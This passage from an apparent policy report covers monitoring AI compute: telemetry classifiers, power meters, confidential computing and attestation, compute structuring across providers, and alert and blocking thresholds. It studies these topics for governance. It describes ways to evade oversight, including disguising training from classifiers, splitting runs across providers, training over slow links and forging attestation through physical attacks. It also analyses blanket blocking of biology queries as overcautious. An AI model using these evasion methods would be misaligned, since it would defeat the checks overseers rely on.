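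An external power meter avoids this dependence and can also check the counters. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's own. For undisguised work, the two rose and fell by almost the same amount. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, which the chip's counters did not show, so the difference between the two readings grew from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts.

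Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would have to go on every monitored chip, and the inspector would need access to the building. A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler. Kimpson and colleagues tested that idea on simulated power data and found that five minutes of readings, taken twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in a small training experiment it required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

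These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is, and the team had not checked its model of inference against measurements from a real facility. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also set off the detector. In a commercial data centre with hundreds of tenants, a meter for the whole building would not identify the customer responsible. Such a meter is more useful for checking a site that one company uses for a single declared purpose.

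*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers how to inspect a chip when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle that takes a predictable amount of work and times the answer. On an Nvidia T4 chip, answers took longer when the chip was also running a language model, and a larger model caused a longer delay. The inspector can tell from the delay how busy the chip is, but not whether it is training. Because constant puzzles would waste computing power, the paper also proposes a test that runs only at random moments and checks whether a block of data is still in the chip's own memory.

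Another way to avoid trusting the operator is to record what enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes attaching devices to every data cable at the boundary to store a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. This would help uncover a forbidden use afterwards, but it wouldn't identify a training run in progress.

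### The cost of a closer look

Rahman and Tajdari say that reading the nine counters doesn't measurably slow the customer's work, but that more detailed measurements can slow it greatly. Their example is WAVE, a 2026 system that identifies different kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy. It uses Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for examining small sections of a program. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200–5,300%, so a job that normally takes an hour would take between 13 and 54 hours.

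Nsight Compute is slow because it runs each section many times to collect all its measurements, as *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) explains. A related tool, Nsight Systems, mostly records when each section starts and stops, and adds very little time. *WarpGuard* (2026), which presents a system for detecting attacks on programs that run on GPUs, reports a similar difference. On one benchmark, the overhead was 9.3× for tracing small blocks of code and 1.3× for tracing whole functions.

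Even a 30% slowdown would be unacceptable on a cluster that costs millions of dollars a day. Simple counters are the only one of these software methods whose overhead is clearly low enough for continuous monitoring. A provider could use a detailed profiler for a few minutes after the counters had raised suspicion, but it would have to attach the tool to the customer's program, which is far more intrusive than reading a chip's temperature. A customer on a bare-metal machine could refuse.

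### Scale, purpose and total computing

None of these experiments shows how a classifier would perform across thousands of chips in a production cloud. Large training runs may be easier to recognise, as Rahman and Tajdari expect, because the chips have to communicate so regularly. But production clouds run a much wider range of software, including inference services with many simultaneous users and large nightly data-processing jobs, neither of which Rahman and Tajdari tested. Big cloud providers could fill this gap by measuring the classifier's errors on their own staff's workloads, since they know what those workloads are.

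A classifier that correctly detects training still doesn't show what the customer is training or why. A provider checking the recommender exception in the November 2026 export rule would have to distinguish training a recommender from training a chatbot, which none of these studies attempted. Telemetry is even less likely to reveal whether a language model is for customer service or a military laboratory. An alarm also doesn't prove that the customer has produced a model, because Kimpson's detector flagged a training run that discarded every update.

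Nor do these classifiers estimate total FLOP. Power readings might seem to offer a way to do so, since every operation uses energy:

total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

It is difficult to estimate the number of operations from energy use because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on Nvidia's A100, depending mainly on the number format. One kilowatt-hour could therefore correspond to between about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

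Knowing the number format of the declared work narrows the range but still leaves a lot of room for hidden work. In the worst case, the team could not rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. In an experiment, the team hid operations equal to 41%. They reduced the worst case to 5.9%, but only by assuming, among other things, that an inspector could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed.

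A compute provider knows more than an inspector with only a power meter, because it can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation from the number of chips rented. For 1,000 H100s over 30 days, that limit is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations. If the classifier identifies 60% of the chip time as training, the limit for training falls to about 1.6 × 10²⁴. At 40% utilisation, the true figure would be only 6.2 × 10²³. The classifier excludes time spent on other work but doesn't remove the uncertainty about utilisation.

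## Encryption, confidential computing and what remains visible

Customers can encrypt their code and data so that a compute provider can't read them, and confidential computing extends this protection to data while the chips process it. The provider can still count a customer's chips and switch them off, so it can enforce limits on who rents how much. Rules about what a customer is computing become harder to enforce, because the protection also removes some of the readings used to recognise training.

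### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Data at rest are in storage, data in transit are moving over a network, and data in use are in the memory of a machine that is processing them. Different parties can hold the key in each case.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and that Amazon has done the same for new files in its main storage service since January 2023. If the provider manages the keys, encryption protects customers against a stolen disk but not against the provider. Microsoft and Amazon let customers control their own keys, in which case the provider can't read the files.

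The two ends of a connection agree on a temporary key to encrypt data in transit. If a customer uploads training data directly to a machine it rents, the cloud provider's network carries only encrypted data. A model provider can normally read prompts sent to its API, because it is at one end of the connection.

An ordinary machine has to decrypt data before processing it, so anyone who controls the host software could copy the data from memory. Compute providers promise not to do this, and according to Heim and colleagues, providers look at customer data only with permission, to keep a cluster running, or when the law compels them. Confidential computing supplements that promise with a technical barrier to access.

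### How the hardware keeps the operator out

Providers often divide a server into virtual machines, which work like separate computers. A program called a hypervisor assigns memory to each one. With confidential computing, the CPU (the server's main processor) encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

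*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the first confidential computing systems protected only the CPU and its memory. Most AI computation runs on GPUs, however, and Nvidia added support to its GPUs with the generation that includes the H100. The CPU encrypts data and puts them in shared memory, and the GPU copies them into its own protected memory and decrypts them there. Newer chips can encrypt the connection directly, which avoids the extra copying. Nvidia found minimal slowdown when it tested inference on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's.

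According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), one protected virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. A large training run would therefore need many protected machines that could verify one another. Traffic between GPUs is unencrypted in an eight-GPU H100 server, but Blackwell encrypts it. Nvidia is extending confidential computing to whole racks with its Vera Rubin hardware, according to the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on the technology.

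### Attestation, step by step

Before sending its data, a customer needs evidence that the machine has these protections. In attestation, a chip provides this evidence by signing a statement of which software and settings it is running. For a virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU, the process works roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia builds a secret key into the GPU, which the chip later uses to prove its identity.
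2. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware (its built-in control software) carries Nvidia's signature. It refuses to run unsigned firmware.
3. The GPU and the driver software in the customer's virtual machine agree on a temporary key for their communications.
4. The customer's software requests signed reports from the CPU and GPU about their identity, firmware and settings.
5. A verification service compares the reports with the values the manufacturers published and checks that nobody has revoked the chips' certificates.
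6. If everything matches, the customer releases the keys to its model and data, and the work begins.
7. When the work ends, the system clears the GPU, and the hardware destroys the temporary keys.

Intel (2026) says its verification service can check a protected virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs together. A successful check proves only that genuine hardware is running the expected software, which could still be training a forbidden model.

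### What the provider can still see

In full confidential mode, the GPU disables its performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the customer is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the level of detail that remote management tools receive "card health-only", but they don't list the readings this includes.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on the chip's own readings, and a provider should assume that it will lose some of them when encryption and confidential computing are on. The provider can still measure power from outside the chip, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, but encryption adds work that could change the power pattern. The provider would have to retest its classifier's accuracy with the protections on.

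The table assumes that the customer has turned on every protection and controls its own keys.

| Information | Visible to the compute provider? | Rules it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's account and payment details | Yes | Enough to block a known customer; ownership rules need further research |
| Chips allocated | Yes | With ownership checks, enough for the November 2026 capacity threshold |
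| Duration of use | Yes | With the number of chips, enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done |
| Power draw | Yes, with an external meter | Shows whether chips are busy; may help distinguish training from inference |
| Network volume, timing and destinations | Yes, outside the server | Enough for a limit on data transfer; may help identify training across many servers |
| GPU performance counters | No | Would help to estimate total computing and recognise training |
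| Code | No | Needed to check a purpose, such as the exception for recommender systems |
| Training data | No | Needed for rules on dangerous data, such as biological sequences |
| Model | No | Needed to block one model and leave the customer's other work alone |
| Prompts and answers | No | Needed to stop individual dangerous requests |

A provider can also use the network to restrict training without reading any data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving a group of chips, for example 128, fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer text prompts, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run.

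If 128 chips each produce 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, they send out about half a megabyte a second in total, well within a limit of 10 megabytes a second. If they had to exchange two bytes for each weight of a 100-billion-weight model, each exchange would total 200 gigabytes and take more than five hours. Working alone, 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Developers could reduce the limit's effect by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, and Scher and Thiergart consider advances in distributed training one of the main difficulties for verification.

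The provider can still block use of a protected machine by disconnecting its network or power, as Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge. But shutting the machine down destroys the temporary keys, so the provider can't preserve the contents of memory as evidence. It can save its records of who rented which chips and for how long.

A government could try to restore access by ordering providers to build a way to decrypt customers' data, though Lu argues that such an order would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

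### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

A customer can also use confidential computing to prove something about its workload while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues give the examples of a developer proving that it ran a particular safety evaluation or did not use a particular dataset.

Suppose a customer wants to show that its chips are running only inference. It agrees with the provider on a program that can run a model but can't train one. Both sides inspect the code and calculate its digital fingerprint. The customer then starts the program in a protected machine, and the attestation report includes the fingerprint. The provider can confirm that the agreed program is running without learning which model it has loaded or what users are asking. For this proof to work, the machine must also block all other code.

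Such a proof could rule out a large training run when rental records alone can't. A customer with 1,000 H100s for 200 days could perform at most about 1.7 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, so the provider can't rule out a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If the customer proves that all the chips were running inference for 150 of those days, the maximum for training falls to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations or 8.6 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations, both below 10²⁵. But if the inference generated synthetic training data, it could still count towards the total under the EU's AI Act.

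This calculation covers only one provider's machines. An attestation from one machine contains no information about any other, so proving that a customer did not train a large model anywhere requires accounting for all of the customer's chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach to testing models for dangerous abilities. A government and a developer could approve the test program together and run it in protected hardware, so that the developer doesn't see the government's questions and the government doesn't see the model's weights. They would also have to check that the tested model was the one the developer deployed. The value of a genuine result would still depend on the quality of the test.

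The basic components are already available. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the company's three latest generations of data-centre chips, and customers can attest the CPU and GPU together. But when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated proofs about AI workloads in production. One method for proving which data a model was trained on still required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier.

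Other proposals need new hardware or facilities. One is a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip that could save samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Another proposal is a data centre that both sides trust, where an inspector could rerun part of a declared workload. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the approaches in their report to need years of development. In 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that chips still lacked protected readings of their own activity.

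Outsiders also have trouble checking the existing system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's design has proprietary components and undocumented functions. A regulator relying on it would have to take some of Nvidia's assurances on trust.

### Weaknesses in the protection

Researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections. According to KU Leuven, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used inexpensive equipment in 2025 to extract sensitive information from protected servers. That October, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced TEE.fail, an attack that could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*).

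*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reported a further weakness in September. An attacker with brief physical access and control of the server's software could interfere with protected machines on both Intel and AMD hardware. On Intel TDX, the attacker could also forge attestation evidence. This matters for AI because Nvidia's GPU protection relies on an Intel or AMD CPU.

The manufacturers responded to the 2025 findings by saying that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to release mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also leaves that company's position unchanged. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing mitigations in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical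 access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer that trusts the data centre's guards and staff, but less reassuring for one that bought the protection to keep the operator out, because the operator controls access to the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement.

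Attackers can exploit some flaws without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found a way for a malicious cloud host to read and change protected memory on AMD systems and forge attestation reports. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with updates, as Intel (2026) did in August for several flaws in TDX. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer can verify a genuine server but unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. This is possible because the check covers the software but not the server's location.

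The reliability of an attestation proof depends on who has physical access to the machine. A tenant that rents chips from an independent cloud normally can't touch them, so it would struggle to forge a proof for its provider through a physical attack. A company that trains models in its own data centre has that access and may have a motive to forge one. Existing attestation is therefore least reliable when companies own their chips, and in those cases a regulator also has no independent provider to ask for records.

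### Whether the model provider can still read prompts

Confidential computing can hide a model provider's work from the cloud company whose machines it rents, while still letting the provider see users' prompts. Nvidia offers AI laboratories a configuration for dedicated machines that shuts out the infrastructure owner, but in which the laboratory's own software and administrators remain trusted. A laboratory using it can still read requests, filter answers and investigate suspicious accounts.

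Confidential inference also keeps prompts secret from the company offering the AI service. The user's device checks the service's attestation, then encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp uses this kind of technology, but SC Media lists it among the systems affected by Sardar's finding.

A provider can still block dangerous requests in such a service by running an automatic filter inside the protected machine. The filter checks each prompt and answer, and blocks forbidden ones without showing them to staff. It works fast enough to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making weapons, provided the filter recognises them.

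Employees can't read past conversations, which makes it harder to investigate misuse, such as by checking whether a block was correct or whether several accounts are working together. A filter that examines one conversation at a time might also miss a dangerous project that a user has split into harmless-looking requests. The protected machine could keep an encrypted history or report a risk score for each account, but users would have to accept that it was disclosing something about them. Updating the filter changes the software's fingerprint, so users' devices would have to accept the new version before the provider could use it to block a newly discovered jailbreak.

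Confidential inference lets a model provider run an AI service without reading users' prompts, but the provider has to choose to operate that way. The output filters that Ansari found in commercial services need readable text somewhere in the system. A compute provider has less choice, because a tenant on confidential hardware can keep both its prompts and any filter results private.

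## Adding up use across accounts and providers

A compute provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have done, but only on its own machines. A developer with accounts at five providers could stay below a cumulative threshold at each one while its total use exceeded that threshold. This is called compute structuring, after a banking offence. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split a large sum into deposits just under that amount. Splitting deposits to avoid these reports is a crime in the US even if the money was obtained legally, and a law on AI training could include a similar offence.

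*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms of compute structuring. In sequential structuring, a developer trains a model for a while with one account or provider, then moves the partly trained model to another. In parallel structuring, the developer trains copies of the model across several accounts or providers at the same time and periodically exchanges updates between them. In masking, the developer disguises training as other work.

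A single provider may be able to detect a run that is split into sequential stages. If a developer divides the earlier example of a 90-day run on 60,000 H100s into three 30-day stages at different providers, each provider records only about a third of 10²⁶ operations but knows it is renting out 60,000 chips. If the developer instead runs three parts in parallel, each provider rents out only 20,000 chips and has less reason to be suspicious.

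### How the proposed detection works

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting all three forms is probably feasible. They worked out what an evader could do under five assumptions, but ran no experiments and analysed no cloud records. They acknowledge that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training.

| Assumption | Why the method needs it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training | Only a few companies have to report |
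| Providers can record chips rented, time, network traffic and chip activity without reading code or data | These records show how large a job is and whether it exchanges data with others |
| Providers can verify their customers' identities | Someone has to know which jobs belong to the same customer |
| Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or a central body | No single provider can calculate the total |
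| Developers want a new model within about 18 months | A delay to three years or more counts as success |

Each provider first compares its jobs with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it. If it exceeds only one or two, it counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10²⁴ for a legal threshold of 10²⁶, because a provider may see only a small part of a larger run.

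Providers then report large jobs to the central body, using a customer identifier instead of a legal name. For each customer, the body adds up jobs that ran one after another. It adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, which suggests they were training copies of the same model. If a total exceeds the legal threshold or the limit on speed, the body marks the customer for inspection.

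The limit on speed follows from the fifth assumption. To take at least three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a developer must stay below about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. But if nobody combines the records, the developer could rent just under that amount from each of nine providers and finish in about four months. The reports are therefore essential even if there are very few providers.

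The limit would also have to fall over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year. After two years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which a developer could perform in four months without exceeding the original speed limit. The most advanced models would be more capable by then, but that matters little if the rule is meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability.

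The method has a more basic weakness in how it connects jobs. It can add sequential jobs together without evidence that one continued another, so a company that ran twelve unrelated experiments of 10²⁵ operations each could face an inspection. It also starts from a single customer's identifier. If two front companies carry out successive stages, the method won't add their jobs together unless someone discovers their common owner.

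Seferis and Fist argue that masking won't defeat the method, because an evader can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. Rahman and Tajdari object that this defence fails if tenants can disguise training from the provider's classifier. Their objection isn't quite fair, because the method relies mainly on a job's size. But a chatbot service running on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would also pass 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Providers could use a classifier to exclude such services from the total, but this would also exclude any disguised training it misclassified.

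### How many providers would have to report

The assumption of fewer than ten providers looks out of date. In 2024, Heim and colleagues named nine leading hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing infrastructure. Some of the nine, such as Apple, mainly use their own chips, but the list left out CoreWeave and the other neoclouds.

The central body would also need reports from providers that are too small to host a whole frontier run but large enough to host part of one. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, shows how little hardware a provider needs to host part of a frontier run. In August 2026, it started training a model with 535 billion weights. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations over three months, on 11 GB200 NVL72 racks. At that pace, the racks' 792 chips pass 10²⁴ operations in a little over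 a month. Marin has only ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

Marin's chips have about the same total TPP as 2,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated the world's stock of AI computing at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 7,000 clusters of that size. Large companies own many of these chips, but the central body would probably still need reports from dozens of providers, some with few staff to prepare them.

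### Training over slow links

Seferis and Fist say their method fails if parallel jobs can train almost independently. For example, a developer might separately train the specialised parts of some language models, called "experts", and combine them at the end. Detection becomes harder still if each part can be small. The experiments they cite trained models of up to one billion weights on four servers, with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist expected a frontier run to exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals even with a 1,000-fold reduction.

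Since then, researchers have trained much larger models over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares its training run with INTELLECT-1, an important early example from 2024. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer GPUs. The totals below for the two newer runs were calculated from the fact that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI.

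| Run | Weights | Tokens | Machines | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 over 40 days | 2.6 × 10²² |

INTELLECT-1's servers computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Covenant-72B was seven times larger, but its exchanges took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. On several standard tests, it performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a conventional cluster.

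Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service instead of connecting directly. A cloud provider hosting one participant would therefore have seen traffic to a storage company that many other customers use. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, had suggested looking for signs of parallel structuring in how much data a customer's machines transfer and which network addresses they contact. They expected this to be difficult unless providers shared information, and thought evaders could probably disguise the patterns.

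Communication between training sites is also becoming normal. Seferis and Fist would treat a training job as suspicious if it exchanged data with the outside world, but Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Customers can train across several Azure regions as if using a single supercomputer, according to *multicluster training*. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A provider that owns all the sites can add up their use itself, as the November 2026 US rule requires for linked data centres, but enforcement becomes a problem when the sites belong to different companies.

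None of the three internet runs reached even the 10²⁴ screening level. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models. Their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. It expected volunteer networks to struggle to gather enough chips, but was more optimistic about overcoming slow connections.

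That forecast is less reassuring about compute structuring, because a well-funded evader can rent chips instead of recruiting volunteers. The evader would still lose some efficiency. According to Epoch AI, training on eight nodes instead of one with a common low-communication method is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 nodes suggests training would take six times as many operations to reach the same performance.

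Volunteer runs create a different problem, because people training on their own GPUs have no compute provider to report them. The Pluralis-8B run split the model among its participants, so nobody held all of it. But a central service admitted participants, so its operator could have refused new ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or assigning intelligence agencies to find such runs. It warns that a lower size limit would make monitoring more intrusive and that competent adversaries might evade the network checks.

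The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that controlling AI computing would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position and accepts that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. But a rule on frontier training doesn't have to cover every computer. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change where developers can find computing power without reducing the amount they need, so large buyers and their suppliers remain important.

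### Why the total comes late

Combining providers' reports takes time even when the reports are complete. Suppose a developer divides a 100-day run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations equally among five providers, and each provider reports the developer's use for each 30-day month 15 days after the month ends. The combined total passes 10²⁶ on day 91. That day's use falls in the fourth report, which arrives on day 135, more than a month after the run ends.

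The central body can act earlier if it looks at the rate of use. The first reports arrive on day 45 and show that the developer used 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. At that rate, the developer would cross the threshold around day 91, which leaves the body about 46 days to investigate and stop the work. Weekly reports would leave more time.

During those 46 days, investigators have to establish that the five accounts belong to the same developer, which may involve company registers, bank records and questions to the customer. They also have to rule out that the total consists of unrelated projects. Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect customers' own declarations and follow up when a classification is uncertain, a process that suits an investigation better than an instant block.

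### Sharing records between competitors

Heim and colleagues found that compute providers already exchange some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, and give records to governments when the law requires it. No comparable system for combining AI usage records appears to exist. Seferis and Fist described such reporting as only partially implemented, and Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to address compute structuring.

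Confidentiality is one obstacle, because a developer's rental records can reveal when it is training a model and roughly how large the run is. Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own, so a developer would not want Google to learn how much it rents from Microsoft. Reporting to a central body would avoid this if the body kept the records secret.

Competition law also limits the commercially sensitive information that rivals can exchange, such as sales to particular customers. The risk is greater in a market with only a few large sellers. US and British authorities were already examining links between cloud companies and AI developers when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers might share information voluntarily before any law requires it, but a legal duty to report to a regulator would protect them better.

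To combine the reports, the central body also needs a common identifier for each customer. One provider may list a customer as a Delaware company, while another lists it as a Singapore subsidiary with a different name and account number. Seferis and Fist propose replacing legal names with customer identifiers, but the body can't match the records if each provider creates its own. An independent registrar could issue one identifier per ultimate owner and reveal the name only when a combined total justified an investigation. The registrar would still depend on reliable ownership checks.

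Pseudonyms would give the largest customers little privacy. Very few developers rent 60,000 chips for three months, so industry observers could often guess which one a record described. The central body could reduce this risk by collecting only monthly totals at first and requesting details of traffic and individual jobs when a total looked suspicious.

The arrangement would also have to work across borders. Seferis and Fist think the main difficulty is political and legal coordination between the United States, the EU and China, and they propose an international regulator with a standard procedure. Heim and colleagues warn that developers may otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight, and that foreign governments may hesitate to use American providers that report on their customers. Allied countries could start sharing records without a worldwide agreement, but they could not count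 what their customers rented from providers outside the group.

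## Alerts, false alarms and the decision to block

Workload classifiers, usage totals and ownership checks all produce alerts, and a provider has to decide how to respond to each one. If forbidden jobs are rare enough, even an accurate detector will flag more permitted jobs than forbidden ones. Acting on a doubtful alert can still be right if wrongly blocking a job would do much less harm than the block might prevent. A model provider can therefore refuse a chatbot request on weak evidence, while a compute provider needs much stronger evidence before it shuts down a customer's cluster.

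### Why most alerts are wrong

If a detector of forbidden jobs were as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier, it would catch 98.9% of its targets and wrongly flag 3.06% of other work. Among 10,000 jobs, 100 of them forbidden, it would flag about 99 forbidden jobs and 303 permitted ones, so only about one alert in four would be right. If just 10 of the 10,000 were forbidden, it would flag about 10 forbidden jobs and 306 permitted ones, and about one alert in thirty would be right.

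In general, let b be the share of jobs that are forbidden, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of permitted jobs that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alert is right is

p = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Catching more forbidden jobs hardly changes this result, because the detector already catches nearly all of them. Reducing f has a much bigger effect. For half the alerts to be right, f would have to fall to about 1% with 100 forbidden jobs and 0.1% with 10. A provider can reduce f by requiring a higher score before it flags a job, but it will then miss more forbidden jobs.

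These figures apply only if the detector identifies the forbidden use itself, which present classifiers do not do. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects training, most of which is legal. If 3,000 of the 9,900 permitted jobs were ordinary training, it would flag nearly all 3,000, and only 3% of its alerts would be for forbidden jobs.

Knowing who its customers are helps a provider more than a better classifier would. Suppose the rule bars only certain foreign companies from training models, and those companies run 300 of the 10,000 jobs, including all 100 forbidden ones. If the provider checks only those 300, it gets about 99 correct alerts and six false ones.

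The published error rates also apply to 30-second windows, and a job that lasts a day contains 2,880 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a permitted job would average 88 flagged windows a day. A provider would have to combine results from many windows, for example by raising an alert only if most windows in an hour look like training. The false-positive rate for whole jobs could then be higher or lower than 3.06%.

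A second, independent piece of evidence can make a weak alert much stronger. An alert with a one-in-four chance of being right has odds of 1 to 3. Suppose the customer also shares its registered address with hundreds of shell companies, which is ten times as common among violators as among honest customers. The odds become 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. This calculation holds only if the two kinds of evidence are unrelated. A second classifier using the same power readings would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

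### When to block

Let C be the cost of blocking a permitted job and H the harm prevented by blocking a forbidden one, measured in the same units. If the job has a probability p of being forbidden, blocking it prevents p × H of harm on average, at an average cost of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

If an alert has a one-in-four chance of being right, blocking is worthwhile only when the harm it would prevent (H) is more than about three times the cost of a mistaken block (C). If the chance is one in thirty, H must be about 30 times C. Stopping 1,000 chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour wastes $48,000 of chip time. If that is the whole cost of a mistake, a provider with a one-in-four alert should stop the chips when this would prevent more than about $150,000 of harm if the alert is right.

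H includes only the harm that the block itself would prevent. If a provider gets an alert on day 5 of a 90-day training run, it can spend a week investigating and still stop the run long before the model is finished. Blocking immediately would prevent little extra harm, so the provider should investigate first. If the alert came on day 89, the provider would have to decide at once.

H also excludes harm that the violator could cause just as easily by other means. Anthropic applies this principle in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, where a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer.

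Providers may weigh the harms of wrongful blocks and misuse differently from society. A wrongful block can lose a provider a paying customer, while the harm from misuse falls mostly on other people, so a provider without legal duties will tend to block too rarely. The June 2026 order gave Anthropic the opposite incentive, because the company faced criminal penalties for serving even one foreign national, while much of the harm from a shutdown fell on its customers.

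The rule is less helpful when the possible harm is catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. If a wrongful block costs a user $1 and an engineered pandemic costs $1 trillion, blocking is worthwhile for any question with more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a pandemic. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so in practice the rule would favour blocking almost everything.

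Blocking almost everything can also delay medical research, so the figure of $1 per question understates the harm. Anthropic defends the block by saying that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. That is a good argument for a temporary block, but it gets weaker the longer the block lasts.

### Responses between logging and termination

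A provider can respond to an alert with measures milder than closing the account. These measures have a lower C, so weaker evidence can justify them.

| Response | Effect | Cost of a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The provider records the alert | Very low | Software |
| Alert | Staff, and sometimes the customer, receive a warning | Staff time | Software |
| Throttle | The customer gets fewer requests a minute or fewer chips | Slower work | Software, with prompt review |
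| Pause with a checkpoint | Training stops after saving its progress | Idle chips and a delay | A person, unless the harm is imminent |
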